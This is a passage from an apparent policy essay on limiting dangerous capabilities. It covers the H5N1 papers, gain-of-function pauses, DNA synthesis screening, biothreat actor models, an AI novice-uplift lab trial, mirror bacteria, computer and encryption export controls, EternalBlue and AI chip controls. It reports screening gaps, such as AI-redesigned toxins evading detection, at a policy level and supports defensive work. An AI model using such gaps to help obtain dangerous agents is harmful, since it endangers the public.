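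American law made this harder. Export controls exempt published research but apply once someone withholds information for security reasons. CTV News reported that those laws would have made it impossible to share the withheld data. In practice, the government could either let everyone read the papers or keep the details from nearly everyone abroad, including the people meant to use them. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency willing to do it.

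In February 2012, after a WHO meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The American board reviewed revised papers in March and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, as KFF reported. NSABB (2012) cited new evidence that knowing specific mutations could improve surveillance, and said that pandemic preparation depends on countries sharing information freely. The members had also come to think the viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed. But one member said the board would have preferred to withhold the details and had concluded that this wasn't feasible, according to CTV News.

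Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the US government accepted the new advice on 20 April. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, which it then granted.

The board still wanted the government to quickly build a system of controlled access for later papers. Michael Osterholm, a member who disagreed with the reversal, wrote that it "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The government asked the board to review only six such manuscripts in more than a decade, according to an expert's statement in National Academies records, which also describes two known cases in which journals rejected a paper because they could not settle concerns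 about sensitive details.

The episode suggests that governments can't improvise selective sharing once a result exists. It is only weak evidence that selective sharing can never work, because nobody tried it. Withholding is easier when a single laboratory holds the secret and has to keep it only for a while. In 2013 Californian researchers withheld the gene sequence of what looked like a new botulinum toxin with no antidote. Tests later showed that the existing antitoxin worked, which removed the reason for secrecy.

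### Pausing the experiments

In January 2012, while the board was still arguing over publication, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended it for almost eight months before three leading researchers called for work to resume, arguing that the conditions for safe research "have been met in some countries". The pause formally ended after a year.

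As far as anyone knows, every signatory kept to the limit. But these scientists also decided what it covered and when it ended, and they had already made the viruses that caused the alarm.

The next pause came from the US government. In the summer of 2014 the CDC found that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The forgotten smallpox vials turned up in the same weeks. In October the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. The pause halted 21 projects, though officials later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a panel to review individual projects, which reviewed only a handful of cases in its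 first years.

Critics and supporters of the research disagreed mainly about the risk of accidents. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with such viruses had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that in a laboratory like his, with its extra precautions, an infection that spread to other people would happen less than once in billions of years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

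Fouchier's figure is hard to believe, because he multiplied many small probabilities as if no mistake could defeat several safeguards at once. The CDC's laboratories were also supposed to be among the most careful in the world. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on records of past infections at ordinary high-containment laboratories, which may overstate the risk at the best ones, but their figures still seem closer to how accidents have happened. If they are roughly right, much of the danger comes from the virus existing at all, so choosing responsible holders removes only part of the danger.

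Because the American limit was a pause in funding, it set a ceiling only for holders of federal grants. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined parts of two coronavirus strains, and the university said it had not needed federal clearance because it had paid for the experiments itself. Laboratories in other countries can also continue such research.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 went further. It stopped federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that the government considers poorly supervised. It also paused such research in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The part about foreign laboratories limits access, while the domestic pause is a ceiling. The deadline passed in September 2025 without the policy, so the pause continued.

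That delay matters because the order defines its subject broadly. It covers work that makes an agent more harmful, more transmissible, or better able to evade immunity or resist drugs, if the results could have serious consequences for society. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. A limit on bomb tests can be a number that seismologists can measure, such as 150 kilotons. Biology has no comparable scale, and officials have to guess what an experiment will produce before anyone does it.

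### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who has read a published sequence still needs the physical DNA, and most laboratories buy it. Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any match, because many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones. Staff also check who the customer is, where they work and whether the order fits that work. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy a piece of a dangerous virus, but a customer with only a residential address probably does not.

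Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association founded in 2009, say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity and screen all their orders. But screening has been voluntary in most countries. A company that skips it saves money, and a buyer with bad intentions needs only one such company. Benchtop machines that make DNA may also let some users avoid suppliers.

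Tests have found gaps in screening even among established companies. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The fragments were harmless as delivered. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team had told the software makers before publishing, and updated programs caught most of the redesigned sequences.

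Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, argues that people who find such gaps should not publish them before a fix exists, or demand a fix by an impossible deadline. He also objects to demanding payment for a report, testing a tool without its operator's consent, and creating a real hazard in the process. His rule on consent is hard to reconcile with purchase tests, since a supplier that expects a test will presumably be more careful than usual. He concludes that the field needs a reliable system for reporting vulnerabilities, as computer security already has.

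The Microsoft team also limited access to its results, which the American flu board could not do in 2012. The team left the most sensitive data out of the paper and gave them to Millett's organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which decides which researchers may see them. Such a limit can evidently work if an institution is ready to run it. Millett's organisation has an easier task than the flu board did, because a few dozen specialists need the data rather than health ministries all over the world.

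Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. Under a 2024 American framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. The framework had only just begun to apply when the May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed that deadline too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers in the EU to screen. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* proposes four tiers of oversight. Screening, customer checks and record-keeping would be enough where governance is strong and most access is through suppliers that screen. Stricter measures would apply where capability spreads faster than supervision.

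Export controls also limit the spread of biological knowledge, and they can get in the way of defensive work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how they affect tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Under American rules, sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in an office in the United States. A licence can take a month or more, while AI companies want to finish their tests in weeks. The Commerce Department's rules make exceptions for many allied countries, but the State Department's rules on military information make almost none for biological agents. Companies may therefore exclude foreign experts or test less.

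As with the flu papers, the rules most restrict careful sharing among a few people. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the controls but exempt approved testers. They point out that the rules also do some good by giving companies a reason to test models before release, since a company might be liable if its public model gave controlled information to foreigners.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

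Screening is most useful if the danger comes from people who can't make DNA themselves or obtain a pathogen another way. A government laboratory can do both. Researchers have built several models to compare the danger from many weak actors with the danger from a few powerful ones.

Sotos concentrates on numbers. If the number of holders N and each one's yearly chance p stay constant, his formula puts the chance that civilisation survives y years at

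(1 − p)^(N × y)

The average lifetime is then about 1 divided by N × p. Suppose a new technique gives 10,000 people the capability, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it. N × p is 0.001, so the average lifetime is 1,000 years and the median about 700. However, the chance of catastrophe reaches 1% after ten years. If N grows by 2% a year, the median falls to about 135 years.

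To see how large N might become, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million, some 180,000 of them on five or more articles. With N at 180,000 and the same p, the median lifetime is 39 years. But being able to use genetic techniques is far from being able to end civilisation, and Sotos himself says that many fewer of these people engineer organisms. His model shows what would follow if a catastrophic method became as easy as routine laboratory work, but it can't be used to predict whether one will.

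Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, include the difficulty of an attack in the model by treating the attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor must complete. The probability of success at each step depends on the actor's power (skill, money and equipment). It follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for actors with little power, then rises steeply and levels off near one. Power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones are rare. If an actor has a chance s of succeeding at each of n equally hard steps, the chance of completing the chain is s^n.

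A made-up example shows what the exponent does. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance at every step, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try once:

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

Nearly all the danger comes from the ten strong actors when there are six steps, and from the many weaker actors when there is only one. *Who Should We Fear More* concludes more generally that if an event occurs, the likely perpetrator is powerful, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds.

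So whether the number of actors matters depends on how hard the task is, and a technology that removes steps changes the answer. In the example, cutting the steps from six to three helps strong actors very little but makes weak ones a thousand times more likely to succeed. The model also leaves out motive. A state may be able to release a pandemic virus but have no reason to, since its own people would catch it.

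Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that by far the hardest step in making a new catastrophic agent is finding out how well it will spread. Spread depends mostly on the organism's surroundings, such as immune systems, behaviour and competitors, so nobody can calculate it from the design. The developer has to test the organism on something close to the real population, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Montague concludes that only well-funded groups that mean to do harm could make a truly new catastrophic agent. He therefore argues that governments should use their intelligence services to look for these groups' programmes and give up what he calls "damaging access-control policies" for ordinary biologists.

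Montague presents his argument as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that small actors pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they conclude the opposite for long chains of steps, so the two papers agree more than he suggests. Montague's point about testing seems right for new organisms, and it also explains why the ferret experiments were so contentious. The researchers carried out a version of the hardest step, and publication made the result available to everyone.

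Montague's case is weaker for organisms already known to spread. He accepts that smallpox, which an attacker could now get only by synthesis, is an exception, but thinks existing vaccines and knowledge would probably contain it. Sotos mentions a more worrying precedent, the 1977 influenza pandemic, which most likely began with an old strain kept in a laboratory. It was mild, but it still spread around the world. Keeping known pathogens away from weak actors is therefore still worthwhile, even if Montague is right about new ones.

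Nelson has since warned against the opposite mistake. Mauroni reports in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* that she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complained that AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and organised groups.

### Novices, AI and a real laboratory

AI might give weak actors advice they would otherwise need a specialist for. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, four leading AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often outperformed human experts on biological questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners with laboratory work.

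Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave half access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other half access to the internet alone. For eight weeks, everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The companies' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

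The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. In the later tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

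The models were worst at helping to assemble DNA, where they often proposed wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. During the study, the AI users came to think the models helped less, while the other group increasingly thought that AI would have helped them.

So few people succeeded that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. By pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. If that factor applied separately at each of three steps, it would compound to 2.9. But their estimate for completing all three central tasks is only 1.3, also with a wide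 range. This may be because the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, which would make the steps less independent than Sandberg and Nelson assume.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, which made the tasks easier than a real attempt. It provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and did not require participants to connect the tasks into one project. But participants had eight weeks to complete the tasks and only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined person could take longer and learn more.

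The result fits Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax, and it is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but those models are now well over a year old. Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with newer models, so there is no good measurement of how much the 2026 models help a novice.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, asking their colleagues not to make mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away.

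Many biological processes depend on molecules fitting together by shape. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes have to cut bacterial proteins into pieces before the body can make good antibodies against them. Mirror proteins would resist those enzymes. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror cell, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. A mirror bacterium would have trouble using ordinary food for the same reason, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and engineers could modify the bacterium to use others. The authors feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could remove them from the environment.

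They considered whether trusted laboratories could work with mirror bacteria safely. For example, engineers can make a microbe depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. But another team could undo that change, and containment sometimes fails, as the CDC's accidents showed. If one laboratory had the illustrative 0.1% yearly chance of a release, the chance of at least one release in 50 years would be about 5%, and a single release might be enough to cause the harm. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless new evidence showed them to be safe. This is the clearest case in biology for a ceiling rather than an access limit, because even a well-meaning laboratory could cause the harm.

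The harm from mirror bacteria remains uncertain. Montague's reasoning gives grounds for doubt, since most engineered organisms do badly outside the laboratory, and a mirror bacterium might starve. However, predators and immune defences are among the usual reasons for such failure, and they might not work against a mirror bacterium. The only conclusive test would be to release one, so it seems reasonable to ask for evidence of safety before anyone builds the organism, even if the chance of disaster is small.

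The scientists gave up little by agreeing to this. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and the article supported that work. Nobody had a mirror bacterium yet, and no country's standing depended on having one. Some of the people best placed to build one signed the article, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had dropped her own work towards a mirror cell.

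In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limit should lie, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. The Biological Weapons Convention bans mirror bacteria only as weapons, but they would most likely first appear in peaceful research. The proposed limit has so far relied mainly on scientists and funders declining to do or fund the work.

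The hardest disagreement is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could produce mirror drugs much more cheaply than chemists can, but it is also one of the main parts missing from a mirror cell. In 2022 Ting Zhu's laboratory in China made a mirror enzyme that can produce the long RNA molecules a ribosome needs. If the limit applies only to complete cells, researchers could assemble nearly all the parts before reaching it, and the last step might then be quick. A limit at the ribosome would leave more time to react, but it would also block a potentially much cheaper way to make drugs that people want.

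## Computers, encryption and hacking tools: controls on digital goods

A limit on a finished product is weak if anyone can buy the parts and assemble them. The US government had this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep fast computers from foreign weapons programmes while ordinary machines got faster every year. It also limited the encryption in exported software. Later its National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost control of hacking tools that anyone could copy in seconds.

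### Fast computers

From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of technology to communist countries. Computers were on its list because they help people design weapons, break codes and track submarines. Supercomputers were fairly easy to control because there were few of them and American firms made almost all of them, but personal computers were harder. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, recounts that officials stopped restricting the first personal computers in January 1985.

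In the early 1990s officials adopted a measure of speed called MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, to tell supercomputers from ordinary machines. They calculated a computer's maximum speed from its hardware, without running a program on it. Exporters needed a licence for machines above a threshold, which from 1996 depended on the buyer's country. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer, about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, could buy computers up to a certain speed, and Iran and Libya could buy almost none.

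The table shows the threshold for civilian buyers in those 50 countries. For the years before 1996, it shows the general American definition of a supercomputer. The figures come from *Export Controls* (2002) and earlier reports by GAO, the US government's audit office, and from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
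|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In August 2000, for example, the industry expected computers with eight mass-market processors, running at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, so officials set the new threshold at 28,000. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. That was 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer.

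Buyers could also link ordinary computers into a cluster that works on a single problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used freely available parts to build clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold at the time. It called the controls ineffective because they applied only to individual machines.

Goodman and colleagues had already proposed a rule for setting the threshold and for knowing when to give it up. Let L be the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile government can get anyway, either by buying a mass-market machine or by building its own. Let A be the lowest speed that any important military use requires, counting only uses that need more than L. A sensible threshold T then satisfies

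L ≤ T < A

A threshold below L burdens sellers without stopping anyone, while one above A lets through machines fast enough to do harm. If no important use needs more than L, no threshold makes sense and the control no longer serves a purpose.

In mid-1995 the study put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It classed a computer as impossible to control about two years after its launch, by which time the maker no longer knows where every machine is. One group of military uses, mostly in research and weapons design, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included detailed weather forecasts and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold could therefore be set between 5,000 and 7,000, but not for long, because the study projected that L would reach about 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The government chose 7,000 in January 1996 and kept it for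 three and a half years, although the study had urged annual reviews.

The computing power needed for a given task, such as designing a particular aircraft, doesn't rise over time, and it tends to fall as programmers find better methods. L rises every year, so it eventually passes what any such task requires. For each task, the control therefore only delays access to enough computing power, though new tasks that need even faster machines may justify keeping it in place. The same reasoning applies to the American controls on AI chips since 2022.

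How much time it gains depends on where L really lies, which was disputed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the Stanford study had no real evidence for its estimate. American firms dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, so China and Russia could not easily get even a 2,000 MTOPS machine elsewhere. In 2002 GAO found that the government had again moved too early. Officials had justified the threshold of 190,000 MTOPS with a prediction from the computer industry, which wanted the sales, that ten companies would soon be selling computers that fast, but only one was.

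GAO called the controls ineffective and then objected when the government loosened them. These positions are consistent because forcing a weapons laboratory to use a clumsier method still slows its work, and a cluster was a poor substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that they did not match a single fast machine.

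Goodman and colleagues judged the Cold War export controls effective "beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases in which hostile countries secretly acquired and used Western supercomputers. Enforcement later became harder. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations after 17 computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and was fined $8.5 million, the legal maximum. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of more than 700 checks on computers exported to China. A follow-up Stanford study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

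Controls on computers were partly meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but they probably did little to achieve this. In 1998 the US Energy Department found that a country new to nuclear weapons could design a simple bomb on a personal computer, according to GAO. Fast computers would help China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because useful simulations need data from real explosions and China had already carried out tests. So limiting access to computers mainly slowed vertical proliferation, the improvement of existing arsenals.

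### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2^k possible keys of k bits. Someone who wants to break the code can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion possible 56-bit keys, 65,536 times as many.

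For many years the US government did not allow general exports of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, but it made exceptions for banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Americans at home could use keys of any length, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, so the limit applied only to foreigners. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government standard with 56-bit keys, had existed since 1977, and by the late 1990s 128-bit products were widely available.

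In practice the export limit affected Americans too. Most companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so they often sold the weaker one at home as well. The Clinton administration used the export rules to influence the domestic market because it wanted the police and intelligence agencies to be able to read the messages of criminals and terrorists. It hoped companies would adopt "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key that officials can obtain with legal authority. In December 1996 it raised the general export limit to 56 bits and removed the limit for products with key recovery.

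Meanwhile, students and volunteers showed publicly how weak the permitted keys were. Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge has described early efforts in which volunteers divided the possible keys among their computers. On 28 January 1997, the company RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Goldberg (1997), a graduate student at Berkeley, announced the same day in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had broken the 40-bit key. About two weeks later, Neumann (1997) reported in *48-bit RC5 bites the dust* that the 48-bit key had been broken. Keys of 56 bits took longer to break, according to The New York Times (1997) and two university web pages, Toronto's *cracking efforts* and Hong Kong's *Brute Force Attacks on DES*.

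| Key length | Date | Computers used | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | August 1995 | those of about 200 volunteers | 31.8 hours | Clayton |
| 40 bits | January 1997 | a university network | 3.5 hours | Goldberg |
| 48 bits | February 1997 | 3,500 computers | 13 days | Neumann |
| 56 bits (DES) | 1997 | volunteers' computers | 96 days | *cracking efforts* |
| 56 bits (RC5) | October 1997 | volunteers' computers | about 250 days | The New York Times |
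| 56 bits (DES) | early 1998 | 50,000 processors | 40 days | *Brute Force Attacks on DES* |
| 56 bits (DES) | July 1998 | one purpose-built machine | 56 hours | *Brute Force Attacks on DES* |
| 56 bits (DES) | 1999 | that machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | about 22 hours | *cracking efforts* |

RC5 is a different encryption method from DES, and testing each possible key takes a computer longer. After the 250-day search, The New York Times commented that such a key would be good enough for a company hiding its quarterly earnings until the next day, but not for protecting the formula of Coca-Cola. The July 1998 machine cost about $250,000, which many governments and some criminals could afford.

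Longer keys, on the other hand, require almost no extra effort from the user. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in a day would need about 13 quintillion years to try every 128-bit key. Faster computers gradually weaken a control on computers, but they make no practical difference to the security of a 128-bit key. An export limit on encryption therefore helps eavesdroppers only as long as it keeps people using short keys.

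By the end of the 1990s, the US export limit could no longer keep strong encryption from people abroad. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them strong. Anyone could download 128-bit software from the internet. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP sent its source code abroad on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

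American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, and online shops needed buyers to trust them with their card numbers. Industry had rejected key recovery, and Congress was considering bills to loosen the export rules. The administration agreed to loosen them in September 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption to non-government users and of retail products to any user. Countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The government still reviewed products before sale and could block sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains.

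The government had worried less about how strong encryption could become than about how many people would have it, since armies had used good codes for decades. The limit did delay the spread of strong encryption somewhat. Its supporters admitted that strong products existed but said that few people used them. That was probably true for much of the 1990s, because most people use whatever comes with their software.

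But the limit also left law-abiding users with keys that a graduate student could break in an afternoon. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could make them use it.

### EternalBlue

The US government tried to restrict who could buy fast computers and encryption software, which were commercial products. EternalBlue, by contrast, was a secret weapon that the government had made itself. The NSA built it to break into computers running Microsoft Windows, using a flaw that Microsoft did not know about, and reportedly used it for more than five years before somebody stole it.

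| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers begins to publish stolen NSA tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a patch that fixes the flaw |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, which uses EternalBlue, spreads around the world |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, which also uses it, spreads from Ukraine |

The Washington Post reported that Microsoft issued the patch because the NSA had warned it after learning of the theft. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

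WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. In England it forced hospitals and clinics to cancel about 19,000 appointments, and the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. NotPetya looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. It began in Ukrainian accounting software and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

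These figures overstate the effect of the leak alone. NotPetya had other ways to spread within a network, and both attackers were governments that could have found other tools, though probably not such good ones so quickly.

The NSA had tried to limit access to EternalBlue in the strictest way, by keeping it secret. In the simple model, N was close to one until April 2017, then rose within a day to the number of people who could download and use a file. Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps helps to explain the effect, because the leak removed by far the hardest steps for everyone else, which were finding the flaw and writing a reliable tool. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen program can be copied to any number of new holders. A limit on access to it is therefore only as good as the security of its most capable holder, in this case the NSA, and the more that holder develops, the more there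 is to steal. The same applies to AI models with hacking ability.

Defenders of such stockpiles can point out that the flaws often stay secret. In 2017 the research organisation RAND estimated from about 200 secret software flaws that outsiders discover about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, about three-quarters of the flaws an agency holds would still be unknown to others after five years. Intelligence agencies also get a great deal of information by using these flaws. But the RAND figure does not cover theft or copying, which were the problem with EternalBlue. The security company Symantec later reported that a hacking group linked to China had used related NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. The group may have copied them from an attack on its own computers.

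The alternative is to report a flaw to the manufacturer, who can fix it for everyone. This works like a ceiling, because it lowers the harm that any holder can do, including the agency that found the flaw. American officials have a procedure for deciding which flaws to report and which to keep. In 2015 the NSA said that it reported more than 90% of the flaws it found, but the rest could still do serious harm if they included one like EternalBlue.

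Microsoft released a patch 59 days before WannaCry. It blocked this way of breaking in, but hundreds of thousands of computers did not have it. An earlier warning would have given their owners years instead of weeks to install it, though the NSA would have lost the intelligence it gathered in the meantime.

### Commercial spyware

Governments that cannot build hacking tools can buy them, so the number of holders no longer depends on how many states have skilled hackers of their own. The best-known example is the Israeli company NSO Group's Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner noticing. Customers have used it against journalists and opposition politicians as well as criminals. In February 2024 Google said that companies selling such tools were behind about half of the known attacks on its products that used previously unknown flaws.

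Governments first tried export controls. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom, added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods. Security researchers protested that the wording could stop them from telling colleagues abroad about flaws so they could be fixed, much as export law had made it harder to share the bird flu papers. The members narrowed the wording in 2017. The United States restricted American companies' dealings with NSO in 2021. In 2023 it barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression.

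Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together on the trade in commercial hacking tools. At a meeting in Paris in April 2025, more than 20 governments supported a code of practice. They agreed to use these tools only lawfully and under supervision, to control their export, and to consider a company's record before buying from it. The code is voluntary and has no inspections or penalties.

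The code aims to keep spyware from governments and companies that would abuse it. It doesn't try to limit how powerful the tools may become, and it accepts that governments will go on buying them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes a similar approach, but nuclear suppliers need large factories, while a spyware company needs a few dozen skilled engineers and can move to another country. Israel, where NSO and several of its competitors began, did not sign the code. Greece and Italy did, although both have had spyware scandals.

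If the code works, it will probably be through its effect on buyers, since a company that loses its richest customers has less money to look for new flaws. Buyers have not been consistent so far. The previous American administration had paused the immigration agency's contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel, but the agency revived it in 2025.

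## AI chips and open-weight models: how fast a fixed capability spreads

AI combines two kinds of goods that governments have tried to control before. Companies train and run models on specialised chips, which are physical products like the fast computers of the 1990s. Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who obtains this file can copy it, as with the NSA's hacking tools. Most plans to keep AI from dangerous users cover the chips, the weights and the online services through which the public uses the models.

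### The case for nonproliferation

The best-known plan is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect AI to help terrorists and small hostile states make pathogens or attack power grids. They think great powers can deter one another, but that such "rogue actors" are too unpredictable to deter, so governments have to limit what these actors can do.

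First, they want governments to treat chips like enriched uranium. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. A seller would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, though buyers with good records could be exempt if they reported every resale. Inspectors and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips stayed where the owner said they were. A chip could also calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known points, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.

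The second measure is to protect the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be secure against terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider it unrealistic to keep out the best intelligence agencies. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than about theft by a rival superpower, because publication gives everyone the weights permanently. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

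Finally, companies would put safeguards on the models they offer to the public. They would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would filter inputs and outputs. They would also check customers' identities so that real virologists could still get help. Companies would be partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

The plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues does not depend on keeping AI from China. They hope that China will guard its own chips, for the same reason that the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Cold War. American chip policy since 2022, by contrast, has mainly been aimed at China.

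### A level that gets cheaper every year

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is unprepared. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she denies that the solution is to stop models that can do this from spreading.

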